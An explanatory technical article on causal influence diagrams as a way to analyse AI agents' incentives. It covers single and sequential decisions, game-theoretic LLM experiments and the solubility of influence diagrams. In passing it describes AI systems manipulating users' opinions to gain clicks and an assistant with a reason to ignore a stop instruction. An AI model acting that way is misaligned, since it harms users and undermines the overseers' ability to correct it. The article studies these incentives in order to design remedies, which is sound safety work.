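# Incentives of AI agents that make a sequence of decisions

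## Incentives when an agent decides once

An agent's incentives are what it has reason to do, given its objective and circumstances. The agent may be a person, a firm or, increasingly, an AI agent. An AI agent is a trained system, usually built around a language model, that takes actions on its own to complete a task. AI safety researchers care about incentives because incentives often let them predict problems without knowing how a system works inside. For example, a recommender system rewarded for clicks has a reason to change what its users like, and an assistant rewarded for finishing a task may have a reason to ignore an instruction to stop.

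Much of the theory concerns an agent that makes a single decision. This greatly simplifies the situation of AI agents, which may take hundreds of steps in one task, deal repeatedly with the same people and other agents, and go through training that rewards or penalises what they did. The one-decision case is still the place to start because its definitions are the clearest and most results about longer sequences are modifications of results for this case. Analysing it requires causal influence diagrams to show what a single agent has reason to know and control, and game theory to cover situations where the outcome also depends on someone else.

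### Decisions, policies and diagrams

A decision is a choice among options, made with certain information. A policy, written π, is a rule that determines what the agent does at each decision, given what it observes there. The rule can involve chance, such as taking an action with probability 0.7. Utility is a number that measures how well things turned out by the agent's objective. Expected utility is the probability-weighted average of utility over all possible outcomes, V(π) = E[U | π], where U is the sum of the utilities if there are several. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected utility.

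In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), Everitt, Ortega and colleagues explain their method with a fitness app. The app recommends a daily calorie intake, and its objective is the user's fitness. The right intake depends on how physically active the user is, but the app's only data on this is a step count from a fitness tracker.

A causal influence diagram is a drawing of such a problem, with one node for each variable. The nodes are of three kinds: decisions, utilities, and chance variables for everything else. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second, and an arrow into a decision means that the agent observes that variable before choosing. Arrows never form a loop. The app's diagram has two routes from activity to fitness:

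- physical activity → step count → recommended calories → fitness
- physical activity → fitness

The diagram shows only which variables depend on which. A full model adds a probability distribution for every node except the decision, which is left to the agent. Suppose half the users are active and half are sedentary, and the step count classifies a user correctly 80% of the time. Fitness is 1 if the calories suit the user's activity level and 0 if they don't. Without the step count, the app can only guess, so its expected utility is 0.5. If it has the count, its best policy is to choose calories for the activity level the count indicates, which raises expected utility to 0.8.

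### What the agent has reason to know

The value of information of a variable is how much an agent's maximum expected utility rises if the agent can observe the variable before deciding. The decision analyst Ronald Howard defined the measure in 1966. In the example, the step count is worth 0.3. If the app could also observe physical activity itself, expected utility would rise from 0.8 to 1, so physical activity is worth another 0.2.

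Without any numbers, the diagram still shows which variables could have such value. The test is d-connection, a rule for reading off whether news about one variable can change what one should believe about another, given what one already knows. Trace a path between the two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and look at each node along the way. Some additions to the app, all from Everitt and colleagues, illustrate the three cases:

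- **Chain** (A → B → C): open unless B is known. Let the app also receive an estimate of walking distance, computed from the step count alone. Any path from the estimate back to physical activity runs through the step count, which the app has already seen. The path is blocked and the estimate is useless.
- **Fork** (A ← B → C): open unless B is known. Exercise makes gym clothes dirty and also makes people fit. As long as the app does not know the activity, a look in the laundry basket would help it.
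- **Collider** (A → B ← C): closed unless B, or something B affects, is known. The tracker's firmware and the user's exercise both affect the step count and are otherwise unrelated. But given a high count, learning that the firmware overcounts makes hard exercise less likely. The observation opens the path.

Two variables are d-connected if at least one path between them is open at every node. The criterion for value of information then runs as follows. Take a graph with one decision D and a variable X that is not downstream of D (an agent cannot observe the results of a choice before making it). Write Pa(D) for what D observes and U(D) for the utilities downstream of D. The graph admits value of information for X if and only if X is d-connected to U(D), given D and everything else that D observes:

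X ⊥̸ U(D) | (Pa(D) ∪ {D}) \ {X}

The symbol ⊥̸ means "is d-connected to". Only utilities downstream of the decision count, because information about a payoff the agent cannot affect does not help it choose.

If the agent already observes X, a positive result means that its best choice may depend on X. If it does not observe X, the result means it has a reason to infer X from what it does observe, as the app infers activity from steps. If the diagram only approximates reality, the agent may also find a way to observe X directly, as in Everitt and colleagues' example of a poker player who sneaks a glance at an opponent's cards.

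### What the agent has reason to respond to and control

If an observation fails the test, its arrow into the decision can be removed without lowering expected utility. Removing all such arrows gives the minimal reduction of the graph, which two of the other criteria depend on. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) sets out all four criteria.

There is a response incentive on X when every optimal policy makes the decision depend causally on X, meaning that changing X after the policy is fixed would change the decision in some circumstances. The graph admits a response incentive on X if and only if the minimal reduction has a directed path X ⇢ D (one that follows the arrows). It is desirable for an AI system to have a response incentive on its off switch.

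A response incentive can also be unwelcome. In an example from the same paper, a university uses a model to predict applicants' grades. Race influences which high school an applicant attended, the school influences the grade, and the model observes the school and the applicant's gender. The model does not observe race, yet there can be a response incentive on it, because the path race → high school → prediction remains after the reduction. There can be no response incentive on gender, which has no bearing on grades in this imagined cohort. Race has no value of information here, since the high school already carries any information race could provide about the grade. If the model could not observe the high school, both results for race would reverse. The prediction would no longer respond to race, but race would be useful to a model that had access to it.

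Value of control is the gain from letting the agent set how X behaves, in addition to making its own decision. The graph admits value of control for X if and only if the minimal reduction has a directed path X ⇢ U. In the fitness app example, with the numbers above, controlling the step count is worth 0.2 because the app would make the count accurate. Controlling the gym clothes is worth nothing because getting them dirty doesn't improve anyone's fitness.

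A variable can have value of control even if the agent cannot influence it. The app would gain from setting the user's physical activity, but no arrow leads there from its decision. An instrumental control incentive also requires that the agent can influence the variable. The agent has this incentive when it can gain utility by influencing X, and the graph admits it if and only if there is a directed path D ⇢ X ⇢ U. In a plain-language account of the four incentives, Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain the definition by splitting the decision into two copies. One copy acts on the world only through X, and the other acts through everything else. If changing the first copy alone changes expected utility, the incentive is present. Formally, the incentive is present if, under every optimal policy, E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U] for some alternative decision d and some set of observations. Here U(X_d) is the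 utility when X takes the value it would have had under d and all else proceeds as the policy dictates. If an optimal policy changes X only as a side effect, and X has no effect on utility, the incentive is absent.

The paper's example is a recommender that chooses posts to get clicks. Posts influence a user's opinions and opinions influence clicks, so the graph contains the path posts → opinions → clicks. The system may therefore have an incentive to make its users more excitable and so easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues propose instead rewarding the system for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original opinions. The recommender can still alter opinions, but it no longer gains by doing so.

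A question-answering system rewarded for accuracy has a similar path, from its answer through the state of the world to the reward. If a respected system predicts a bankruptcy, the prediction may scare off investors and cause the bankruptcy. The 2019 paper analyses a remedy proposed by Stuart Armstrong, which uses a coin toss for each question. On heads, people read the answer but the reward is always zero, which cuts the path between the world and the reward. On tails, the system is rewarded for accuracy but nobody reads the answer, which cuts the path between the answer and the world. The system therefore never has both a reason to influence the world through its answer and a way to do so.

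The table applies the four criteria to the fitness app, assuming that it observes the step count, the estimated distance and the firmware version.

| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical activity | possible | possible | possible | ruled out |
| Step count | possible | possible | possible | ruled out |
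| Estimated distance | ruled out | ruled out | ruled out | ruled out |
| Firmware | possible | possible | possible | ruled out |
| Skill of the firmware's designer | ruled out | possible | possible | ruled out |
| Dirty gym clothes | possible | ruled out | ruled out | ruled out |
| Fitness | does not apply | ruled out | possible | possible |

### Soundness, completeness and their limits

A graph can establish at most that an incentive is possible. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, calls a graphical criterion sound if, whenever it rules out an incentive, the incentive is absent from every decision problem with that graph. A criterion is complete if it rules out the incentive whenever the graph alone is enough to do so. This means that if a complete criterion does not rule out an incentive for a given graph, the incentive is present under some choice of probabilities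 and utilities.

All four criteria are sound and complete when there is a single decision. To prove completeness for instrumental control, take any path D ⇢ X ⇢ U, let D be 0 or 1, let every later node on the path copy the one before it, and set everything else to zero. The optimal policy chooses 1 and gets utility 1. If X is instead held at the value it would have had if D were 0, utility drops to 0, so the incentive exists. Completeness was harder to prove for value of information. Researchers had known since the 1990s that the d-connection test was sound, but d-connection guarantees only that two variables can be statistically dependent, and dependence need not change the best utility the agent can reach, so Everitt and colleagues had to construct a case in which it does.

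The graph can therefore still indicate an incentive that the agent does not have. If every user of the fitness app were equally active, the step count would be useless to the agent, but the graph would look the same. Such cases require unusual parameter values, and Carey notes that d-connected variables are dependent in almost all models with a given graph. A more practical problem is that the graph does not show how strong an incentive is, so an overwhelming incentive and a negligible one look alike. The analyst must also know the right graph and assume that the agent optimises perfectly, which no actual agent does. The graph is thus more useful when it shows that an incentive is absent. If a designer removes every path from the decision through users' opinions to the utility, the agent has no incentive to influence those opinions, whatever the parameter values, so long as the graph is right.

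Researchers still use the diagrams. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the same three kinds of node to formalise the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls the method purely descriptive and points out that an incentive affects an agent's behaviour only if it enters the agent's own decision problem.

### Two agents, one round

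When the outcome also depends on other agents' choices, an agent's best policy may depend on their policies. Formally, a game lists the players, the actions open to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of actions. The best-known game is the prisoner's dilemma. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the version below to test language models. Each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

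| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who cooperates gives up 1 so that the other player gains 2. Defecting yields 3 instead of 2 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Defection is thus a dominant action, meaning that it does better than the alternative whatever the other player does. This is true for both players, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

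Most games have no dominant action, so game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of policies, one per player, where no player can gain by changing only its own policy. Formally, a set of policies s* is a Nash equilibrium if uᵢ(s*) ≥ uᵢ(sᵢ, s*₋ᵢ) for every player i and every alternative policy sᵢ, where s*₋ᵢ denotes the policies in s* of all players except i. John Nash proved around 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one Nash equilibrium if players may randomise. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to defect.

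Other games have several equilibria. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each either swerves or goes straight. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, they crash and each gets −10. In one equilibrium the first driver goes straight and the second swerves, and in another they do the reverse. In a third, each goes straight with probability one tenth. The payoffs don't determine which equilibrium the drivers will reach, and each driver would like to convince the other that they will go straight no matter what.

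Recent language models mostly defect in the one-round prisoner's dilemma, as the theory predicts. Every recent model that Tewolde and colleagues tested always defected. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models to maximise their own points, and eight defected essentially every time. GPT-4o, the oldest of the nine, sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected.

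The same experiment also challenged an assumption behind the dominance argument, that the two players choose independently. The researchers told each model that the other player's decision-making was X% similar to its own. Six of the nine models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. A simple calculation supports them. Suppose the other player will join a switch to cooperation with probability b and will otherwise keep defecting. Cooperation then has an expected payoff of 2b, against 1 for mutual defection, so it is better when b exceeds one half. People have long disputed whether this reasoning is good. Evidential decision theory treats one's own choice as evidence of what a similar player will do. Causal decision theory counts only what the choice causes, so it recommends defection even against a near copy. GPT 5.4 mini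 defected at every level of similarity. Causal influence diagrams build in the causal view, because influence in them runs only forward from a decision.

### What a second decision adds

When payoffs arrive at different times, the agent needs a way to add them up. The standard method is to multiply payoffs by a discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay. A stream of payoffs u₀, u₁, u₂, … is then worth u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …, and a constant payoff u forever is worth u/(1 − δ). At δ = 0.9, a payoff ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. In repeated games, δ can also be the chance of another round. Tewolde and colleagues toss a biased coin after each round to decide whether there is another, so δ = 0.9 means ten rounds on average. The arithmetic is the same whether the agent is impatient or expects the game to end soon.

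With a second decision, the analysis must also account for the agent's own later choices. If the fitness app gives advice every morning, today's calories may affect how active the user is tomorrow. Physical activity can then depend on an earlier decision, so the instrumental control incentive that the table rules out becomes possible. One can sometimes still use the one-decision analysis by holding all other decisions fixed, or by treating the whole policy as one big choice. But Everitt and colleagues point out that later policies usually do adapt when circumstances change, and that a single big choice no longer shows at which decision an incentive arises. Memory also matters, because an app that has lost last week's step counts may face a different problem from one that kept them.

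More information never hurts an agent that decides once and alone, since it can ignore what it does not need. But an opponent who knows that the agent is better informed may play more cautiously and leave it worse off. Other players' reactions can also help an agent. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people cooperated in 56.1% of their decisions with the same partner and in 28.5% when partners changed. Most of the language models in the study did not show this pattern. Qwen cooperated in every round under both conditions, and Llama cooperated more with changing partners than with a fixed one.

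In a single round where both players move at once, neither can act on the statement "I will cooperate if you do", because neither sees the other's move before choosing. If one player moves later, that player can make the statement as a promise and then keep or break it. The other player should believe the promise only if it is credible, meaning that the speaker would still want to keep it when the time came.

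## Incentives at one decision when the agent also makes others

The diagram and its probabilities determine whether an agent that makes only one decision has an instrumental control incentive on a variable. When the agent makes two decisions, whether it has this incentive at one can also depend on what it does at the other.

Carey illustrates the problem with a combination lock whose code is 9, 9. The agent makes two decisions, setting each dial in turn to a digit from 0 to 9. Its utility is 1 if the lock opens and 0 otherwise. If the agent sets the first dial to 9, it has good reason to control the second, because only a 9 there opens the lock. If it sets the first dial to 8, the lock stays shut whatever the second dial shows, so the agent gains nothing by controlling the second. Whether the agent has an incentive to control the second dial therefore depends on how it sets the first.

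In their 2019 paper on single decisions, Everitt and colleagues announced a second part on several actions and several agents, but the work came out in pieces. Their 2021 paper still treated a single decision. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues report a complete graphical test for value of information with several decisions, which holds if the agent remembers enough. A later, much expanded version of *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) covers response and control incentives with several decisions. Carey and four co-authors describe the multi-decision work there as "entirely new". This work is also a chapter of Carey's 2024 thesis.

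### Four versions of an incentive

Carey fixes the agent's behaviour at every decision except the one in question, Dᵢ. Let π be a policy for all the decisions, and let π₋ᵢ be its rules for the decisions other than Dᵢ. Each rule gives the probability of each action, given what the agent observes. Chance variables are described in the same way, so adding π₋ᵢ to the model turns the other decisions into chance variables. Dᵢ is then the only decision left, and the one-decision definitions apply to it.

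What remains open is which policies π to consider. Carey distinguishes four versions, where A stands for "all" and E for "exists":

| Version | The incentive at Dᵢ is present when the other decisions follow |
|---|---|
| A-pre-optimal | every policy |
| A-optimal | every optimal policy |
| E-optimal | at least one optimal policy |
| E-pre-optimal | at least one policy, optimal or not |

The two "optimal" versions describe a system trained to its best possible performance. The "pre-optimal" versions also cover a system that is partway through training or that never learns to do the task well. In all four, the agent still chooses optimally at Dᵢ, given what it does elsewhere.

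The only optimal policy for the lock sets both dials to 9. The agent then gets 1, but would get 0 if the second dial showed a 4 instead. The control incentive on the second dial is therefore present under every optimal policy, but not under every policy, because it disappears when the first dial is at 8. So the lock has an A-optimal, an E-optimal and an E-pre-optimal incentive, but no A-pre-optimal one.

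The incentive can also be present but weak. An untrained agent that sets the first dial at random chooses 9 one time in ten, so getting the second dial right is worth 0.1 to it. As it learns to set the first dial to 9, this value rises towards 1. The incentive is absent only if the agent's policy never sets the first dial to 9.

The four versions form a chain, whatever the type of incentive:

A-pre-optimal ⟹ A-optimal ⟹ E-optimal ⟹ E-pre-optimal

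The proof has three steps. If an incentive is present under all policies, it is present under all optimal ones, because every optimal policy is a policy. If it is present under all optimal policies, it is present under at least one, because an optimal policy always exists when there are finitely many options and observations. If it is present under at least one optimal policy, it is present under at least one policy, again because every optimal policy is a policy.

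The converse of each implication is false, as some variations on the lock show. In two of these variations, the agent can use a key instead of setting the first dial, and the key opens the lock whatever the second dial shows. The table gives the control incentive on the second dial in each case.

| Payoffs | A-pre-optimal | A-optimal | E-optimal | E-pre-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each dial opens a box of its own, worth 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
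| Both dials must show 9, worth 1 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| The same, or use a key, also worth 1 | no | no | yes | yes |
| The same, but using the key is worth 2 | no | no | no | yes |

If the key is worth 1, dialling 9, 9 and using the key are both optimal, and the second dial matters only to an agent that dials 9, 9. If the key is worth 2, every optimal agent uses it, so only an agent that has not yet learned to do so has a reason to care about the second dial. All four versions of the problem have the same diagram, with one path from each decision through its setting to the utility, so the diagram alone cannot show which version is present.

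### What the graph can still rule out

The one-decision graph tests can still show that an incentive is absent. Applying them at Dᵢ means redrawing every other decision as a chance variable and running the usual test. If the test rules the incentive out, no model with that graph has any of the four versions of it.

To see why, suppose one of the four were present. By the chain of implications, the E-pre-optimal version would be present too, so the incentive would exist at Dᵢ under some policy π. Writing π₋ᵢ into the model gives a one-decision model whose graph is the redrawn one. Because the one-decision test is sound, the redrawn graph would have to pass it, which contradicts the assumption that it failed.

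When the fitness app gives advice on both Monday and Tuesday, it may have a control incentive on Tuesday's activity when choosing Monday's recommendation. The graph rules out this incentive for Tuesday's recommendation in all four versions, however the app behaved on Monday, because Tuesday's activity is not downstream of that day's recommendation.

The converse would be that whenever the graph passes the test, some choice of probabilities and utilities produces the incentive. Carey derives this only for the weakest version, E-pre-optimal. In that version, the analyst may choose any rule for the other decisions, just as one may choose any probabilities for a chance variable. This makes the problem the same as the one-decision problem, for which the test is complete. The other versions restrict that choice, requiring that the rules be part of an optimal policy or that the incentive hold under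 every rule the other decisions could follow.

For example, suppose the app writes itself a note on Monday and reads it on Tuesday before recommending calories, and only Tuesday's calories affect fitness. The graph contains the path

writing decision → note → Tuesday's calories → fitness

so the test does not rule out a control incentive on the note. But whatever the numbers, the app has an optimal policy that recommends the best intake and ignores the note. Under that policy, what the note says makes no difference. The A-optimal incentive is therefore impossible on this graph, and so is the A-pre-optimal one.

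The E-optimal incentive is possible, though, because another optimal policy is to write down the best intake and follow the note. Under that policy, a change to the note would lower fitness. A similar construction works for control incentives on any graph that passes the test. Suppose every variable on the path, including any later decisions, copies the one before it, and utility is 1 if a 1 arrives at the end. Copying is then optimal, and interfering with any variable on the path lowers utility. So for control incentives, the converse fails only for the two versions that begin with "all".

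All four versions keep the agent's other rules fixed while the analyst imagines a change to the variable, although Everitt and colleagues point out that those rules may adapt. Suppose the lock opens on either 9, 9 or 4, 4. Under each optimal policy, the agent has a control incentive on the second dial, because moving that dial alone would leave the lock shut. But if the second dial were stuck at 4 and the agent knew this from the start, it would set the first dial to 4 and lose nothing. So the definition correctly measures the second dial's value within a given plan, but it can overstate what the agent would lose if it could plan again.

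### Influence as a side effect

Control incentives leave out effects that do not increase the agent's utility. For example, a recommender may change its users' opinions only because the videos they most like to click on are also persuasive. The users would have clicked on these videos anyway, so the system gains nothing from changing their opinions, but the change may still be harmful.

To cover such cases, Carey defines an impact incentive. One picks a baseline policy π′, such as showing only neutral posts, a measure δ of the distance between two values of a variable W, and a threshold c. There is an incentive to impact W if, for every optimal policy π,

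E[δ(W_π, W_π′)] > c

where W_π is the value of W under the policy π. In words, every optimal agent moves W some distance from where the baseline policy would have left it, whether or not this helps the agent.

For a single decision D, the graph admits an impact incentive on W if and only if both W and some utility are downstream of D, possibly on separate paths. If W is not downstream, no policy can change it. If no utility is downstream, all policies are equally good, so the baseline is optimal, and its distance from itself is zero. If both are downstream, an incentive arises when D is 0 or 1, its value is copied along both paths, and the baseline policy always chooses 0. The optimal choice is then 1, which changes W from its baseline value. With several decisions, impact incentives have the same four versions, and the same rule determines when all four can be excluded.

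The two kinds of incentive call for different remedies. If the worry is that a recommender will manipulate users' opinions to get clicks, it is enough to give it an objective that ignores any effect on clicks that comes through opinions. Opinions can then still drift, and users may still discover new interests. If the worry is drift from any source, such as extremist content by politically motivated creators, the designer may want the system to resist it. One way is to subtract a penalty λδ(w, w′) from the utility, where w′ is the baseline value and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Carey points out that this gives the system a control incentive on opinions, since it can gain by keeping them close to the baseline. Whether a control incentive is bad therefore depends on what the system has an incentive to do with the variable.

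### One learner, two diagrams

Even for a single decision, the result can depend on how the analyst draws the agent. Carey credits Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, with an example that uses Q-learning. A Q-learning system estimates from experience how much reward each action will bring in each state, then takes the action with the highest estimate.

Suppose a recommender can show either a calm post or an angry one. Posts affect clicks only through the user's mood. A calm post leads to 1 click on average and an angry post to 3. After training, the system's estimates are 1 and 3, so it shows the angry post. There are two natural ways to draw this:

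- **Maximising reward:** post → mood → clicks, with clicks as the utility. If the post were angry but the mood were what a calm post would have produced, clicks would fall from 3 to 1. The system has a control incentive on mood.
- **Maximising the estimate:** post → estimated clicks, with the estimate as the utility. The post still affects mood and clicks, but neither of them affects the estimate. Changing the mood leaves the utility at 3, so there is no control incentive on mood.

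Both diagrams describe the same physical system with the same behaviour. In the second diagram, the effect on mood counts as a side effect, even though the system settled on angry posts because of how they affect people's moods. As Carey says, harmful influence on the state may still be "finely-tuned to the agent's objective".

In the second diagram, the absence of the incentive means only that interfering with the mood after training would not change the estimate. This is correct, but it does not show that the recommender is safe. The impact test does better in this case because mood and a utility are downstream of the post in both diagrams. But it also flags harmless side effects, so it cannot replace the test for control incentives.

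### Checking a diagram against the system

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the most developed proposal for choosing the right diagram. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Researchers can test this by experiment, at least in principle.

In the simplest example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right, but the floor is icy and a quarter of the time it slips in the opposite direction. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3. Suppose the cheese is instead on the left with probability 0.9, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this. If it starts going left, its choice is a decision. The mouse would also change its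 choice if the ice made it slip more than half the time.

A further experiment separates the mouse's goal from its means. If the researchers cut the link between the mouse's position and the cheese, changes to the ice should no longer affect what the mouse does, because its position was only a means to the cheese. The mouse's response to how it obtains the cheese does not depend on anything further downstream, so getting the cheese is the utility.

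To keep track of such experiments, Kenton and colleagues give each variable a second node, called its mechanism, which represents the rule or probabilities that determine the variable. An arrow between two mechanisms means that changing one changes the other. A decision's mechanism is the agent's rule, so one expects arrows into it. They argue that the graphical tests for incentives are reliable only if no other mechanism has an incoming arrow.

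The Q-learner violates this condition when it is drawn as maximising its estimate. If angry posts calmed people down and the system were retrained, its estimates would change and so would its choice of post. Training has fitted the utility in that diagram to the effects of posts on mood, so the utility is not a fixed standard. An analyst should check whether the objective was learned in this way before accepting that an incentive is absent.

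Kenton and colleagues find the same problem in Everitt and colleagues' remedy for manipulative recommenders, which is to reward them for predicted clicks. The graph shows no control incentive on users' later opinions. But click models are commonly trained on past data, which include clicks by users whose opinions the recommended posts had already changed. If people reacted to posts differently, a model trained this way would make different predictions, and the recommendations would change too. The system would then be adapting to the ways in which it can influence people, and the remedy would have failed. Everitt and colleagues probably had another way of predicting clicks in mind, for which their conclusion holds, but their diagram fits both methods.

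Christiano's 2019 objection also applies to actor-critic systems, in which a critic predicts the reward of each action and an actor picks the action the critic rates highest. Kenton and colleagues compare several diagrams of such a system. If only the critic is treated as an agent, the system appears to have no incentive to influence the state of the world or the reward, which is wrong. Their own procedure identifies two agents: the actor, which maximises the critic's rating, and the critic, which maximises the accuracy of its predictions. The single-agent definition doesn't apply to this diagram, and they say a multi-agent definition would have to capture the two agents' combined influence. Leaving out the critic gives a coarser but still accurate diagram, in which one agent acts to get reward and has the expected control incentives on the state and the reward.

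The experiments also require deciding what counts as part of the system. A finished thermostat would not adapt if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, so by this definition it is not an agent. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. Similarly, reinforcement learning (training by reward) counts as an agent, but the policy it produces generally does not once training has stopped. For questions about goal-directed behaviour, Kenton and colleagues recommend treating the process that created a system as part of it.

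This procedure still depends on the analyst's choices. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that whether a variable is a decision or a utility depends on which other variables are in the model. If the true utility is missing, the procedure labels its direct causes as utilities. They advise including only variables that the analyst knows how to measure and change. Carey considers the approach promising but notes that the result still depends on what the analyst treats as a mechanism and what as an ordinary variable.

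The procedure can also miscount agents when there are several decisions, because it assigns decisions that serve the same utility to the same agent. Kenton and colleagues tried it on a game in which a human and a robot each make two decisions and both pursue the human's goal, which only the human knows. The procedure attributed all four decisions to a single agent.

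## What an agent needs to know and remember when it will choose again

An agent that makes several decisions can sometimes make up later for what it did not know earlier, so the value of an observation at one decision depends on what the agent will know and do at the others. The value of information is still how much the observation raises maximum expected utility, but the maximum is over the agent's whole policy. The agent may therefore change its rules at every decision when it gains or loses the observation. The four versions of an incentive in Carey's thesis instead hold the rules at the other decisions fixed.

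Suppose the fitness app drafts a plan on Monday and revises it on Tuesday, and only the revised plan affects the user. If the app sees the step count on both days, hiding the count on Monday costs nothing, because the app can correct the draft. Now suppose that the calories matter on both days, that each day's fitness is worth up to 1, and that the user is equally active on both. As before, a guess is right half the time and the step count 80% of the time. The app's best total is then:

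- 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 if it never sees the count
- 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 if it first sees the count on Tuesday
- 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 if it sees the count on Monday and remembers it

Seeing the count on Monday is worth 0.6 compared with never seeing it, but only 0.3 compared with seeing it a day later. Dittmer and Jensen show how to calculate such differences in *Myopic Value of Information in Influence Diagrams* (2013, first presented in 1997). They warn against treating the future as a fixed payoff and measuring only how much the observation improves the present choice. This method leaves out any improvement to later choices. In the example, it would fix Tuesday's payoff at 0.5 and put the value of the count at 0.3 instead of 0.6.

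### Solubility

Early work on influence diagrams assumed no-forgetting, where the agent knows at each decision everything it observed and did at earlier decisions. *Evaluating Influence Diagrams using LIMIDs* (Nilsson and Lauritzen, 2013; first presented in 2000) drops this assumption. In its diagrams, anything the agent has forgotten by the time of a decision has no arrow to that decision.

In one example, a pig breeder raises pigs for four months and then sells them. Healthy pigs sell for more. Once a month, a vet tests each pig for a disease, using a test that is not very reliable, and decides whether to treat it. The breeder keeps no records of individual pigs, so the vet bases each decision only on the latest test.

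Without records, the best rule for the third month depends on the rule for the second. If every pig was treated in the second month, a positive test in the third is more likely to be a false alarm than if none were. With full records, the second month's rule would not matter, because the breeder could look up whether the pig had been treated.

A diagram is soluble if the decisions can be put in an order such that, at each one, the agent can choose optimally without knowing which rules it followed at the ones before. For the formal definition, add to each decision Dᵢ an extra parent Πᵢ that stands for the rule used there. Write Fa(Dᵢ) for the decision together with what the agent observes at it. The diagram is soluble if there is an order in which, for every i and every j < i,

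Πⱼ ⊥ U(Dᵢ) | Fa(Dᵢ)

where ⊥ means "is not d-connected to". The pig breeder's diagram is not soluble, but any diagram with no-forgetting is. Solubility also allows some forgetting. A robot that always sees its exact position in a maze can forget how it got there.

In a soluble diagram, we can find an optimal policy by working backwards. We find the best rule for the last decision, treat that decision as a chance variable that follows the rule, and move to the decision before it. Earlier rules don't affect which later rule is best, so Nilsson and Lauritzen can calculate the later rule as if the agent had chosen at random until then.

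### Removing useless observations

The same backward order can be used to find the observations the agent doesn't need. The link from an observation to a decision is useless if it fails the one-decision test for value of information, with the other decisions treated as chance variables. The procedure removes every useless link into the last decision, then every useless link into the one before, and so on. The resulting diagram is the minimal reduction. Nilsson and Lauritzen prove that it is unique and still soluble, and that its best policy does as well as the original diagram's.

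Suppose the app reads the step count on Monday and writes a note. On Tuesday it reads the note and the same step count, then recommends a number of calories. Only the calories affect fitness.

1. On Tuesday, the note adds nothing about the user's activity to what the step count already shows, so its link goes.
2. The step count is still informative on Tuesday, so its link stays.
3. On Monday, the note no longer leads to any utility. There is nothing for the step count to improve, so its link to the note goes too.

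If one started with Monday, the step count would pass the test, because the note would still lead to fitness through Tuesday's recommendation.

If the app cannot see the step count on Tuesday, the note becomes useful, but the diagram is no longer soluble. A note that reads "1" could mean that the user is active or sedentary, depending on the rule the app used to write it.

### A complete test for soluble diagrams

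Nilsson and Lauritzen showed that their procedure never removes a valuable observation, but not that every link it keeps could be valuable. Van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022) proved the latter for chance variables in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*. In a soluble graph with a link from a chance variable X to a decision D, some choice of probabilities and utilities gives X positive value for D if and only if the link survives in the minimal reduction. If the agent does not already observe X, one can add the link and run the same test, as long as the new graph is soluble.

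In one example, a person suggests an action to an AI system at each step. The test leaves the links from these suggestions in place, so the system can benefit from considering the suggestions, which may carry information about the reward.

The proof is harder than for one decision, as their two-decision example shows. X is a fair coin toss, 0 or 1. The agent sees X at its first decision, D, and picks 0 or 1. At its second decision, D′, it sees X again and its choice at D. It gets 1 point if its choice at D′ equals X. Under the one-decision proof, the agent would copy X at D and pass the copy on at D′. But the agent can always pick 0 at D and still match X at D′, so observing X at D does not increase its score.

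The removal procedure still leaves the link X → D in place, because the graph contains two more variables that this task doesn't use. One is a hidden variable Q that affects the utility. The other is a clue about Q that depends on the choice at D and that the agent sees at D′. Van Merwijk and colleagues use these variables to add a second task. Let Q consist of two random bits, numbered 0 and 1. The choice at D determines which bit the clue reveals. At D′, the agent names one bit and states its value. It gets 1 point if the stated value is correct and another point if that bit's number equals X.

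To be sure of both points, the agent must name bit X and know its value, so it must have picked X at D. The table compares this with the best it can do if it cannot see X until D′, in which case it may as well always pick 0 at D.

| Sees X at D? | X | Bit revealed | Best statement at D′ | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0 | 0 | true value of bit 0 | 2 |
| yes | 1 | 1 | true value of bit 1 | 2 |
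| no | 0 | 0 | true value of bit 0 | 2 |
| no | 1 | 0 | a guess at bit 1 | 1.5 |

Without the observation at D, the agent averages 1.75, so X is worth 0.25 there.

The general proof extends this idea. With one decision D, it is enough to pick one path from D and another from X to the same utility, and to reward the agent when the values arriving along them match. With several decisions, the path from D may run through a later decision, where the agent could do something other than copy the value it receives. To give it a reason to copy, van Merwijk and colleagues set it another task there, with its own pair of paths. If these run through further decisions, those decisions need tasks too. The result is a tree of tasks with the link X → D at its root.

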